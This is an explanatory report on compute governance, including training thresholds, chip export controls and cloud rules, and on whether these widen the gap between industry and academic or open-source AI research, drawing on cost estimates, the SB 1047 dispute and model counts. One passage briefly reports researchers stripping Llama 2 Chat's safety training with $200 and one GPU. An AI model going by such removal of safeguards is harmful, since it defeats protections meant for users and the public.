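# Effects of Compute Governance on Academic and Open-Source AI Research

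## Computing power, the research gap and the rules in question

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing power, or compute, to observe, steer or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments impose duties on developers who carry out very large training runs, restrict exports of advanced chips, and control who may rent such chips through the cloud. The rules are aimed mainly at large companies and rival states. But universities, and developers who let anyone download their models, depend on the same chips and often on the same cloud providers, and most of them have far less compute. The gap in compute between large AI companies and universities or other non-corporate developers is called the compute divide, and some critics fear that compute governance widens it.

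### Why AI needs computing power, and how to count it

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are in effect very long lists of numbers called parameters. During training, a language model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next, and the training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. Most of this work runs on GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that perform huge numbers of these operations at once.

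More training compute has so far improved AI systems' general performance fairly predictably, which is why companies spend so much on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data and algorithms as other ingredients, and points out that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with much less compute than the largest models use.

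For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in *ScAn-Bench* (2026) is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how to change each parameter takes about four more.

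Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^9 × (3 × 10^11), or 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Compute rises steeply for larger models because developers with more compute tend to increase both parameters and training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), an influential study of how best to split a fixed compute budget, recommends increasing the two in equal proportion. A model ten times larger should therefore be trained on ten times as many tokens, which requires a hundred times the compute.

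The formula leaves out a part of the calculation that grows with the length of each text, so it undercounts for models trained on long documents. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, the result also depends on which parameters are counted. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which estimates the training compute of a range of open models, counts only the active ones. For Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, that gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, roughly thirty times as much, so a law that relies on such a number has to specify which parameters to count.

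### From operations to chip-hours and money

For planning a project, the H100-hour is a more practical unit than the FLOP. It is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs are slower than this because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the rated speed, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours, 10^25 about 7 million and 10^26 about 70 million.

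The conversion at 40% utilization is rough, and a skilled team on a single machine can beat it. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed short stretches of training on the kinds of hardware universities own and extrapolated to whole runs. With default settings, the runs took about six times as long as the chips' rated speed implies, or roughly 17% utilization. Careful tuning made them 4.3 times faster on average, which raised utilization to something like 70%. One of their models, Pythia-1B, is about the size of the model in the worked example. It needed four days on eight H100s, or 768 H100-hours, while the formula at 40% gives about 1,260.

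AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists what Amazon's cloud business charges for reserved blocks of chips. For the months up to October 2026, an H100 costs $5.19 per hour in most US regions and $4.72 in Europe and most of the other regions listed. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, describes an index that averages prices across many providers and types of contract. The index stood at $2.80 in March 2026.

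| Training compute | H100-hours at 40% use | Cost at $5.19 (AWS) | Cost at $2.80 (SemiAnalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP (worked example) | 1,260 | $6,600 | $3,500 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $360,000 | $200,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $36 million | $20 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $360 million | $200 million |

These sums cover only one successful run, not failed attempts, trial experiments or salaries. They may also be too low by now. SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

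A machine with eight H100s would take about a year to perform 10^23 FLOP, a century for 10^25 and a thousand years for 10^26. Khandelwal and colleagues treated eight GPUs, often older and slower types, as the upper end of normal academic hardware in 2024.

### Three kinds of research

How much any of this matters to a researcher depends on what the researcher does.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is small enough to run on one good desktop graphics card, yet *ÜberWeb* puts its training at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 1.2 million H100-hours, or about $6 million at the AWS price. Smaller runs are within reach of some universities. Khandelwal and colleagues found that eight H100s could train a model of 160 million parameters in a day and one of 6.9 billion in 32 days. They could not train the larger model on a single chip of any type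 they tested, whatever memory-saving methods they applied.

Academics have a particular reason to want such runs, since they are the ones likely to do controlled experiments on why a method works. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its gains to its training objective, but about three years later, more careful experiments showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought.

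Adapting or studying an existing model takes far less computing power. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new material. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same formula to it, with fewer tokens. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, roughly a thousand books, takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is three to four H100-hours, or less than $20. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from scores, takes more computation per token because the model must first generate the text and a reference copy must usually evaluate it. By that paper's count, it takes about ten operations per parameter per token instead of six. Much published work fits budgets of about this size. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) finds that language-research papers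 that report their GPUs rarely use more than 32.

All such work depends on somebody else having paid for the original training and released the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model. An open-source model also has a licence that allows free use, change and redistribution, and some definitions require the developer to publish the code and training data too. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Fine-tuning usually requires only the weights, but a study of how training data shaped a model's behaviour also requires the data, and a company building a product needs the licence. A legal exemption may cover open-source models but not those that are only open-weight.

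The cheapest kind of research only involves querying a company's model over the internet. A psychologist who gives a chatbot a thousand questionnaires needs no GPUs, just a budget for usage fees. Those fees have been falling. According to Observer, Nvidia told investors that token prices dropped by nearly 60% between May and November 2026, even as chip rentals became more expensive. But the researcher gives up control, because the company can change or withdraw the model at any time, and outsiders cannot inspect its parameters or retrain it.

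### Three kinds of rule

Compute appeals to regulators partly because chips, unlike easily copied data and algorithms, are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this makes compute detectable (a large data centre is hard to hide), excludable (a seller can refuse a buyer) and quantifiable, and that only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. They also recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone.

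A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a model or its developer. These duties can include notifying the government, testing for dangerous abilities and securing the model against theft. Thresholds are meant to let officials learn about the most capable models before the public does, and to make developers look for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, without burdening everyone else. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in 2025, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, and lawmakers elsewhere have chosen similar thresholds. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Algorithms improve each year, so developers can build more capable models with the same compute. A fixed threshold therefore gradually comes to cover models that are no longer among the most capable,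 or misses some that deserve attention.

Chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to particular countries. The main example is the US controls on China, which began in October 2022. They are meant to slow a rival's technological progress, especially in military uses, by denying it the best hardware. They focus on data-centre chips, with exceptions for consumer products such as gaming cards, and have never been a complete ban. Observer reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Unlike a training threshold, an export control applies before any training takes place, so it can affect a buyer who wants chips for a small project as well as one who wants them for a huge model.

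The last kind of rule covers remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them. An export control can stop a chip from being shipped to a foreign customer, but it doesn't stop that customer from renting the chip remotely. Controls on rented computing try to close that gap. Some require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report certain large jobs run by foreigners, as the 2023 order proposed. Others require providers to get a licence before serving particular customers. Universities are partly shielded from these rules because many own their machines. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s, the H100's predecessor, at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from AWS for five years. But a laboratory that needs a hundred chips for one month has little choice but to rent them or ask for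 time on a public machine.

### What would count as an effect of the rules

The compute divide is older than most of these rules. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that academics were falling far behind industry and that this was one reason professors were leaving for companies. Some of the research they cited dates from 2020, two years before the October 2022 chip controls. A large gap today therefore doesn't prove that compute governance caused it. Assessing the rules' effect means asking whether they make the gap wider than it would otherwise be.

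Factors other than regulation can also widen the research gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) names two barriers that may compound each other: unequal ability to win funding and unequal access to machines. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that compute was correlated with national funding but not strongly with whether the work took place in a university or a company. Prices matter too. AWS charged $3.93 per H100-hour in Ohio in March 2025 and $5.19 in the summer of 2026, a change it attributes to supply and demand. A laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore buy about a quarter fewer hours by the end of that period.

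A fair test also has to include a rule's effects on people it doesn't cover. No university is likely to train a model at 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level will hardly ever bind one directly. But if the threshold led a company to stop releasing its weights, academics who fine-tune and study those models would lose research material even though the rule didn't apply to them. Rules can also help researchers indirectly. A duty that requires only the largest developers to spend time and money might slightly narrow the research gap, and chips that a manufacturer is barred from selling in China may end up cheaper for buyers elsewhere.

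China is a separate case because the chip controls are meant to leave its developers with fewer advanced chips, so a shortage among Chinese researchers would be an intended effect. It is harder to predict whether Chinese universities will lose more than Chinese companies. A large company can rent computing power abroad, stockpile chips or pay more, while a university department usually can't.

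## Arguments that the rules widen the gap, and arguments that they do not

A rule about computing power can bind a university laboratory directly, but more often it would affect the laboratory through the cloud company that rents out chips, the seller that chooses its customers, or the firm that trained the model the laboratory studies. Critics of compute governance worry about both kinds of effect. Defenders mostly reply that the rules are too narrow to affect a university, and some add that governments could use their control of compute to give researchers more of it.

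### How the rules could widen the gap

The most familiar argument is that compliance takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. A developer above a threshold may have to write a safety plan, test the model, hire an auditor and answer to a regulator. Much of that work costs about the same whatever the size of the model. If it costs $2 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $200 million training run and 40% to the cost of a $5 million one, so the small developer trains less or gives up while the large one continues. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies like Google can set up compliance and monitoring systems, but startups will find it much harder. The argument only works if the rule covers small developers. If it does, they should report spending a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large developers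 do, and some should stop training just short of the threshold.

Customer checks take time and money. A cloud company or chip seller has to find out who the customer is and what the chips are for, and in some cases needs a government licence before it can deliver. A large firm has lawyers and a long-standing account with the supplier. A professor has neither, and may have a grant that runs out before the supplier delivers. A supplier that fears a penalty may also turn away small or foreign customers. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss such checks for very large purchases, acknowledge a sceptic's worry that a threshold set high today will eventually cover a sizable part of the industry as everyone uses more compute. Longer waits and more refusals for universities than for companies, starting after the rule came in, would be evidence that the checks widen the gap.

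Companies might also stop publishing their models' weights. A company whose model crosses a threshold may be liable for harm the model helps cause. The company can watch for misuse and withdraw the model while it runs only on the company's own servers, but not once the weights are public. Publishing weights therefore carries more legal risk than selling access, and a company with little to gain from openness may decide to keep them private. University researchers would then have to use older or smaller models, or pay for access to a closed one.

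Open weights weaken compute governance because anyone who downloads a trained model skips the expensive training that the rules are meant to control. Sastry and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and a single GPU. They call the release of weights a significant threat to regimes that rely on controlling compute, and want governance in place before such weights become widely available. A government that relies on compute controls therefore has a reason to discourage open release, even if its first rules do not mention it. But companies also close their models for commercial reasons, so blaming the rules for a loss of open models would require evidence that releases fell above the threshold and not below it, mainly among companies subject to the law.

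Finally, rules could make chips scarcer, and scarce chips go to whoever can pay most. Sastry and colleagues expect that a hypothetical yearly cap on AI chip production would raise prices and hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute, some of whom might drop out of the market. Export controls, by contrast, cut supply in the target country and may increase it elsewhere. In either case, the evidence would be a price rise after the rule, followed by universities cutting their purchases more than companies do. That price rise will be hard to separate from those with other causes, such as the one that AWS attributes to supply and demand.

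### Why the effect could be small, or run the other way

The simplest reply is that universities don't train models anywhere near the thresholds. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough compute for 10^26 FLOP costs at least $100 million, and conclude that no "university lab or start-up" will operate at that level. At 2026 prices, it would cost $200 million to $360 million. This is a good answer to concerns about compliance costs and about customer checks that start at the same level, but it doesn't address withheld weights or chip prices.

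The reply also depends on where the threshold is set. The 2023 US executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a weapon. A training run of that size costs $200,000 to $360,000, which a well-funded university group could pay. The reply therefore needs to be checked separately for each threshold, against the models that universities have trained.

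Duties that apply only to the largest developers could even narrow the gap by slowing those firms alone. This effect is plausible but probably tiny, because adding a few per cent to the leading companies' costs would hardly reduce so large a gap. A rule that delayed their releases by many months might matter more, and the delay would be visible as longer intervals between their models.

Governments can also hand out compute. Sastry and colleagues count allocation, along with monitoring and enforcement, among the main powers a government gains by controlling compute. They write that it may become important to narrow the gap between the AI industry and academia, startups and community projects, and name the US National AI Research Resource as one attempt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also suggests that governments use compute governance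 to strengthen independent and academic science. Sastry and colleagues caution that subsidised compute needs oversight like any other compute, and that extra chips are useful only to people with the skills to run them.

A government can pay for a public supercomputer without imposing a threshold or an export control. A generous programme may make up for the harm a rule does, but the rule still causes that harm. Public computing and the rules are linked mainly by a political bargain, in which legislators pass new duties and new computing in the same bill. Whether researchers gain from the bargain depends on how many chip-hours they actually receive.

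### Centralisation and the proposed guardrails

Sastry and colleagues also warn more broadly that governing compute could concentrate power. They write that control over compute is fairly widely spread at present, although only a few firms make the chips. The more authority a government takes over large concentrations of compute, the more it centralises a resource on which economic and political life increasingly depends. Powerful groups, including corporations, may then try to use that authority for their own ends, for example through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A large AI company might lobby for licence conditions that only it can meet. Sastry and colleagues add that mechanisms for shutting down chips remotely create security risks, and that central records of who uses compute would attract thieves.

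To limit these dangers it proposes five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale AI computing, and chips not meant for AI, out of the rules.
- Protect privacy, for instance by checking only direct buyers of very large amounts of compute.
- Impose controls in advance only against harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
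- Bind the regulator with limits on its powers and with procedures such as public consultation, judicial review and published reports.

Exempting small-scale computing would protect most academic projects from direct duties, and a yearly review could preserve that protection as ordinary projects grow. But a review can also lower a threshold, and Sastry and colleagues expect some controls to prove too loose. None of the five guardrails deals directly with the harm from withheld weights, because it comes from a rule that applies, as intended, to a large company.

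### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Both sides made their case in unusual detail in 2024, over a California bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, so the predictions about its effects were never tested.

The final bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Before training, the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. Yearly outside audits were to begin in 2026. Operators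 of very large computing clusters had to record the identity, means of payment and purpose of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. This rule applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer, with the same duties, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much compute costs $60 million to $110 million at 2026 prices. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/125,000 of the compute threshold.

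Opponents nevertheless predicted serious harm to universities. In a commentary for *Fortune*, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) called the bill a "death knell" for academic AI. She argued that the shutdown requirement would make people afraid to build on open models, and that students would lose access to the models they study. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford, and the University of Southern California signed a statement that also warned of a chilling effect on open releases, according to the state chamber of commerce, which itself opposed the bill (CalChamber, 2024). A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would gradually be phased out, damaging safety research. Companies that publish open models, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, made similar arguments.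 The AI Alliance, a group that includes Meta and IBM, said in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that compliance costs might discourage open releases and deprive smaller companies of models.

The supporters had a good answer on the shutdown requirement. In June, two months before Li's article, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had proposed amendments limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls. It assured open-source users that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The committee also called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and noted that the threshold was roughly ten times the compute of the most advanced models at the time.

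Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, predicted in a letter with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organisations central to open AI development, that startups and academic institutions would soon pass the bill's threshold. Li conceded that academic models fell below it in 2024, but said a shift of investment towards the public sector would carry them over it. Mozilla's prediction is hard to defend because of the bill's $100 million test. If chips became so cheap that 10^26 operations cost less than that, the bill would no longer cover a model of that size, so a university could cross the threshold only by putting $100 million worth of computing into a single model. Li's argument is coherent, since a large public programme might one day do that. Even then, the bill might not have applied, because it defined a developer as an individual, company or other "nongovernmental organization",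 which arguably excluded government bodies.

Supporters largely accepted the prediction about open weights but disputed whether the outcome was bad. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, granted that open models help certain kinds of research and that liability might make companies think harder before releasing one. It called this extra caution desirable because nobody can recall weights after release. Many of the signatories worked with open models every day. Academics were therefore on both sides, and much of their disagreement was about how dangerous future open models would be, which counting releases could not settle.

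A high threshold in the fine-tuning rule spares academics who adapt a model, but it leaves the original developer responsible for what others do to the model below that threshold. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could make guarantees about such changes. It cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, about 200,000 tokens, begin to change a model's behaviour, compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A higher threshold may therefore give companies more reason to keep their weights private.

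Wiener's amendments of 15 August eased both sides of this problem. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by one of the bill's sponsors, lists a permanent $10 million floor on the fine-tuning threshold, which a regulator could otherwise have reset from 2027 with no minimum cost. Original developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and the state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also dropped a rule that would have required cloud companies to publish uniform prices but let them give academics discounts. Startups and larger companies had objected to the rule, though it might have made it harder for the biggest buyers to negotiate better terms than everyone else.

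The bill offered researchers CalCompute, a public computing cluster that even Mozilla applauded. The amendments moved it to the University of California, but the final text only set up a group to design it, and only if a later budget provided the money. Opponents complained in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that it had shrunk to a feasibility study. They had a point, because the benefit to researchers depended on a budget and the duties on developers didn't.

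Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill for a different reason. He objected that rules based on cost and compute could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but he didn't base his case on harm to universities. A law that followed his reasoning and covered small, specialised models could reach more academic developers than SB 1047 would have. California later adopted a narrower law, SB 53.

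The arguments on both sides yield predictions that evidence from other laws, chip controls and public programmes can check:

- No university trains a model above the legal thresholds.
- Where a rule does cover small developers, compliance takes a larger share of their budgets than of large companies' budgets.
- Licences and customer checks delay or exclude universities more often than companies.
- Companies publish fewer open weights above a threshold than below it, and the difference appears only once the rule exists.
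- When controls make chips scarce, universities lose more of their supply than large companies do.
- Thresholds slow the largest developers enough for others to catch up.
- Public programmes deliver enough compute to make up for whatever the rules cost researchers.

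## Evidence from publications and records of trained models

Universities and companies rarely publish how much computing power they own. Researchers have therefore measured the compute divide indirectly, by tracking who writes the papers at leading conferences and who trains the largest models. Both records start long before governments began to regulate compute, so they show how the gap developed without regulation.

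### Who publishes at the leading conferences

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 prestigious computer science conferences, some on AI subjects such as computer vision and others on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They wanted to know whether AI research became more concentrated after 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image recognition contest. The win was unexpected and suddenly made GPUs important for AI research. Because it was also unrelated to the publishing plans of particular universities or companies, they could treat it as a natural experiment.

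Ahmed and Wahed used the generalised synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had never taken off. Comparing the years before and after 2012 would not have been enough, because large technology companies might have published more in every field anyway. The method measures how closely each AI conference followed the trends shared by non-AI conferences before 2012, then projects each AI conference forward as if it had kept following them. The estimated effect of deep learning is the difference between this projection and the actual number of papers.

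By this estimate, the technology companies among the world's 500 largest firms together published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. This was a big increase, since the group averaged 23 papers per computer science conference. Universities in the top 50 of the QS world ranking gained 40 papers, while those ranked 201 to 300 lost 14 and those ranked 301 to 500 lost 5. Companies published more on their own, and when they worked with universities they mostly chose elite ones. The best-known universities gained almost as much as the companies did, so the divide also ran within academia.

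The estimate is reliable only if deep learning did not affect the comparison conferences. If researchers at large companies moved from software engineering to AI, for instance, those conferences would have lost their papers, the projection would be too low, and the companies' gain would look bigger than it was.

There is stronger evidence that a split occurred than that compute caused it. Ahmed and Wahed compared the wording of papers and found that large technology companies wrote more about deep learning than either elite or other universities did. An advantage in compute could explain this, but so could an advantage in data or staff. They cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for large companies between 2004 and 2018, and they attribute the split only partly to compute.

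### Who trains the largest models

Counts of models reflect compute use more directly than counts of papers. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of 650 notable models with estimates of their training compute. They classed a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter among models of its time. This threshold rises as models grow, so general growth in compute cannot by itself change each sector's share of large models.

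In the early 2010s, academic laboratories trained around 65% of large models. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%, and in 2022 industry-only teams trained around 81%. Joint academic-industry teams have produced about a fifth of large models since 2012, up from under 10% in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that these collaborations helped academics move into industry and so contributed to its dominance.

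A list of "notable" models can favour companies, which have the customers to make a model widely used. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore dropped models that qualified only through wide use or a prominent deployment. They kept those that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were highly cited for their period. This makes it less likely that the fall in the academic share comes from how the list was compiled.

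The gap was widest among models that learn from data without human labels, such as language models. Companies working alone produced 16 of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, while academic institutions working alone produced one. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but the model still used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest industry model.

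The gap between industry and academia was smaller in everyday research than in the largest training runs, where it was more than a hundredfold. In papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team, while others had about the same equipment as academics. The fivefold gap in typical hardware is more relevant to most researchers.

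Money explains only part of the fall in the academic share. Besiroglu and colleagues also note that few universities employ the engineers needed to keep a large cluster running, and that many leading AI companies own data centres or can use them cheaply. They add that academics work on a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a choice of topic rather than a loss.

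### Working with other people's models

To look for signs of such a change in topics, Besiroglu and colleagues counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in these words in a subfield was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. This is a correlation, and companies may have moved into the same subfields because those subfields were becoming profitable.

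They also found academics turning to open, pre-trained models from industry. Their main example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 for anyone to download. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference. The count includes papers by company researchers, so it is weak evidence about academics. But a shift by academics is plausible on cost alone, since fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch.

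In 2012, many academics still trained leading models themselves. They now depend more on what companies publish, and companies publish less than universities do. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model. They found that all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and estimated that all-industry teams would do so about 49% of the time. A rule that discouraged companies from releasing weights would therefore harm academics more today than it would have in 2012.

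### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The newest count for a full year covers 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the university's institute for human-centred AI, takes its numbers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of models. It lists 95 notable models for 2025:

| Who built it | Notable models, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 91.6% |
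| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Universities | 1 | 1.1% |
| Others | 2 | 2.1% |

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of them. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) counted 51 models from industry and 15 from academia for 2023. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) presents Epoch AI's data as of 26 November 2026, but describes the 2026 numbers as incomplete.

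The drop from 15 academic models to one is probably exaggerated, because the definition of "notable" has changed. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required 1,000 citations for a model to count as highly cited, and Epoch AI now requires 5,000. It also includes any model that cost more than $1 million to train, or 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. A company's model can meet the cost threshold on the day of release, but a university model usually has to set a benchmark record or wait years for citations, so some academic models from 2025 may be added later.

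Joint work between universities and companies also makes models harder to classify. Epoch AI sorts models by the authors' employers, and treats a model as joint only if at least 30% of the authors come from each side. A company model with a fifth of its authors at a university therefore counts as industry. Stanford HAI's tally by organisation lists four notable models for Tsinghua University in 2025 and three for the University of Illinois, although only one model that year was purely academic. Authors' employers also don't show whose chips were used, or how many. A professor may train a model on cloud time donated by a company, and a company researcher may need only one GPU.

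Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The larger version of Apertus, an open model trained by two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, used roughly 1.3% as much compute. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Swiss AI's *About Apertus*, so its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. That is about 4.5 million H100-hours, worth $13 million to $23 million at 2026 prices.

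ProtT5-XXL used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry training run at the time, so the largest academic runs have not clearly fallen further behind relative to industry. Academic institutions also still train large models. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced Apertus 1.5 in July. In September, MBZUAI (2026), an AI university in Abu Dhabi, released six models with up to 375 billion parameters, with their code and training data. But these projects are exceptions. ProtT5-XXL and Apertus both ran on government-funded supercomputers far beyond the budget of an ordinary department.

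Most universities have much less. Princeton announced in 2024 that it would buy 300 H100s, which made it one of the better-equipped universities in the world. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 brief, Meta announced in the same week that it would buy 350,000. Meta's chips could do in under eight hours what Princeton's do in a year. Computing power has since become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, although some of these companies rent much of theirs to others.

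Publication records now suggest almost the opposite. According to Stanford HAI, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and industry's contributions to each year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This is probably because companies publish less of their work, rather than because they lack chips, and recent papers have also had little time to collect citations. Ahmed and Wahed's approach would therefore be a poor guide to the compute divide today, because a company can dominate training while publishing few or no conference papers.

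Secrecy also weakens the records of models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their largest models. Epoch AI lists training compute for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. Where a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, which will mislead if the developer has found a more efficient way to train. Epoch AI expects its "confident" estimates to be right within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones within a factor of thirty. Grok 4 used about eighty times as much training compute as Apertus. A threefold error would leave that gap large, but a thirtyfold error could almost close it or widen it to a factor of thousands. Companies may also have trained bigger models than Grok 4 without saying so.

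### The gap and the dates of the rules

| Date | Models | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Academics train about 65% of large models | |
| Early 2020s | Academic share is about 10% | |
| 2022 | Industry-only teams train about 81% of large models | First US chip controls on China, October |
| 2023 | 51 notable models from industry, 15 from academia | US order on reporting runs above 10^26 FLOP, October |
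| 2024 | Nearly 90% of notable models come from industry | |
| 2025 | 87 notable models from industry, one from academia | EU duties on general-purpose models, August |

Academics had lost most of their share of large models before the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. The European Union's duties on general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, began almost three years later, so neither policy can have caused that earlier loss. Companies and universities are also unlikely to have been anticipating the rules, since Ahmed and Wahed found the shift in papers published before the end of 2020.

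Economic trends alone are enough to widen the gap in computing between leading developers and a laboratory with a fixed budget. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to International Energy Agency figures reproduced by Stanford HAI, GPU computing in 2024 cost about one five-hundredth of what it did in 2006. On average, a laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore buy about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. If both trends hold, the ratio between the computing used in leading runs and what that laboratory can buy will grow about 3.5-fold each year. Evidence of a regulation's effect would have to show the gap widening faster than this.

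The gap began before the rules, but the rules may have widened it since. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that industry's share of notable models rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, after both the chip controls and the US reporting order. The timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the rise, because companies were also spending heavily on AI in those years after the success of ChatGPT, and the changing definition of "notable" may account for some of the increase. The chip controls also left American universities free to buy chips, so they could have hurt those universities only indirectly, through higher prices or cautious suppliers.

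The record is too short to assess the EU's duties, which took effect with only five months of 2025 left. Some of the models released in those months had begun training earlier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts more than 30 models by June 2025 above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU adds further duties. Their developers had therefore committed to very large runs before the duties applied.

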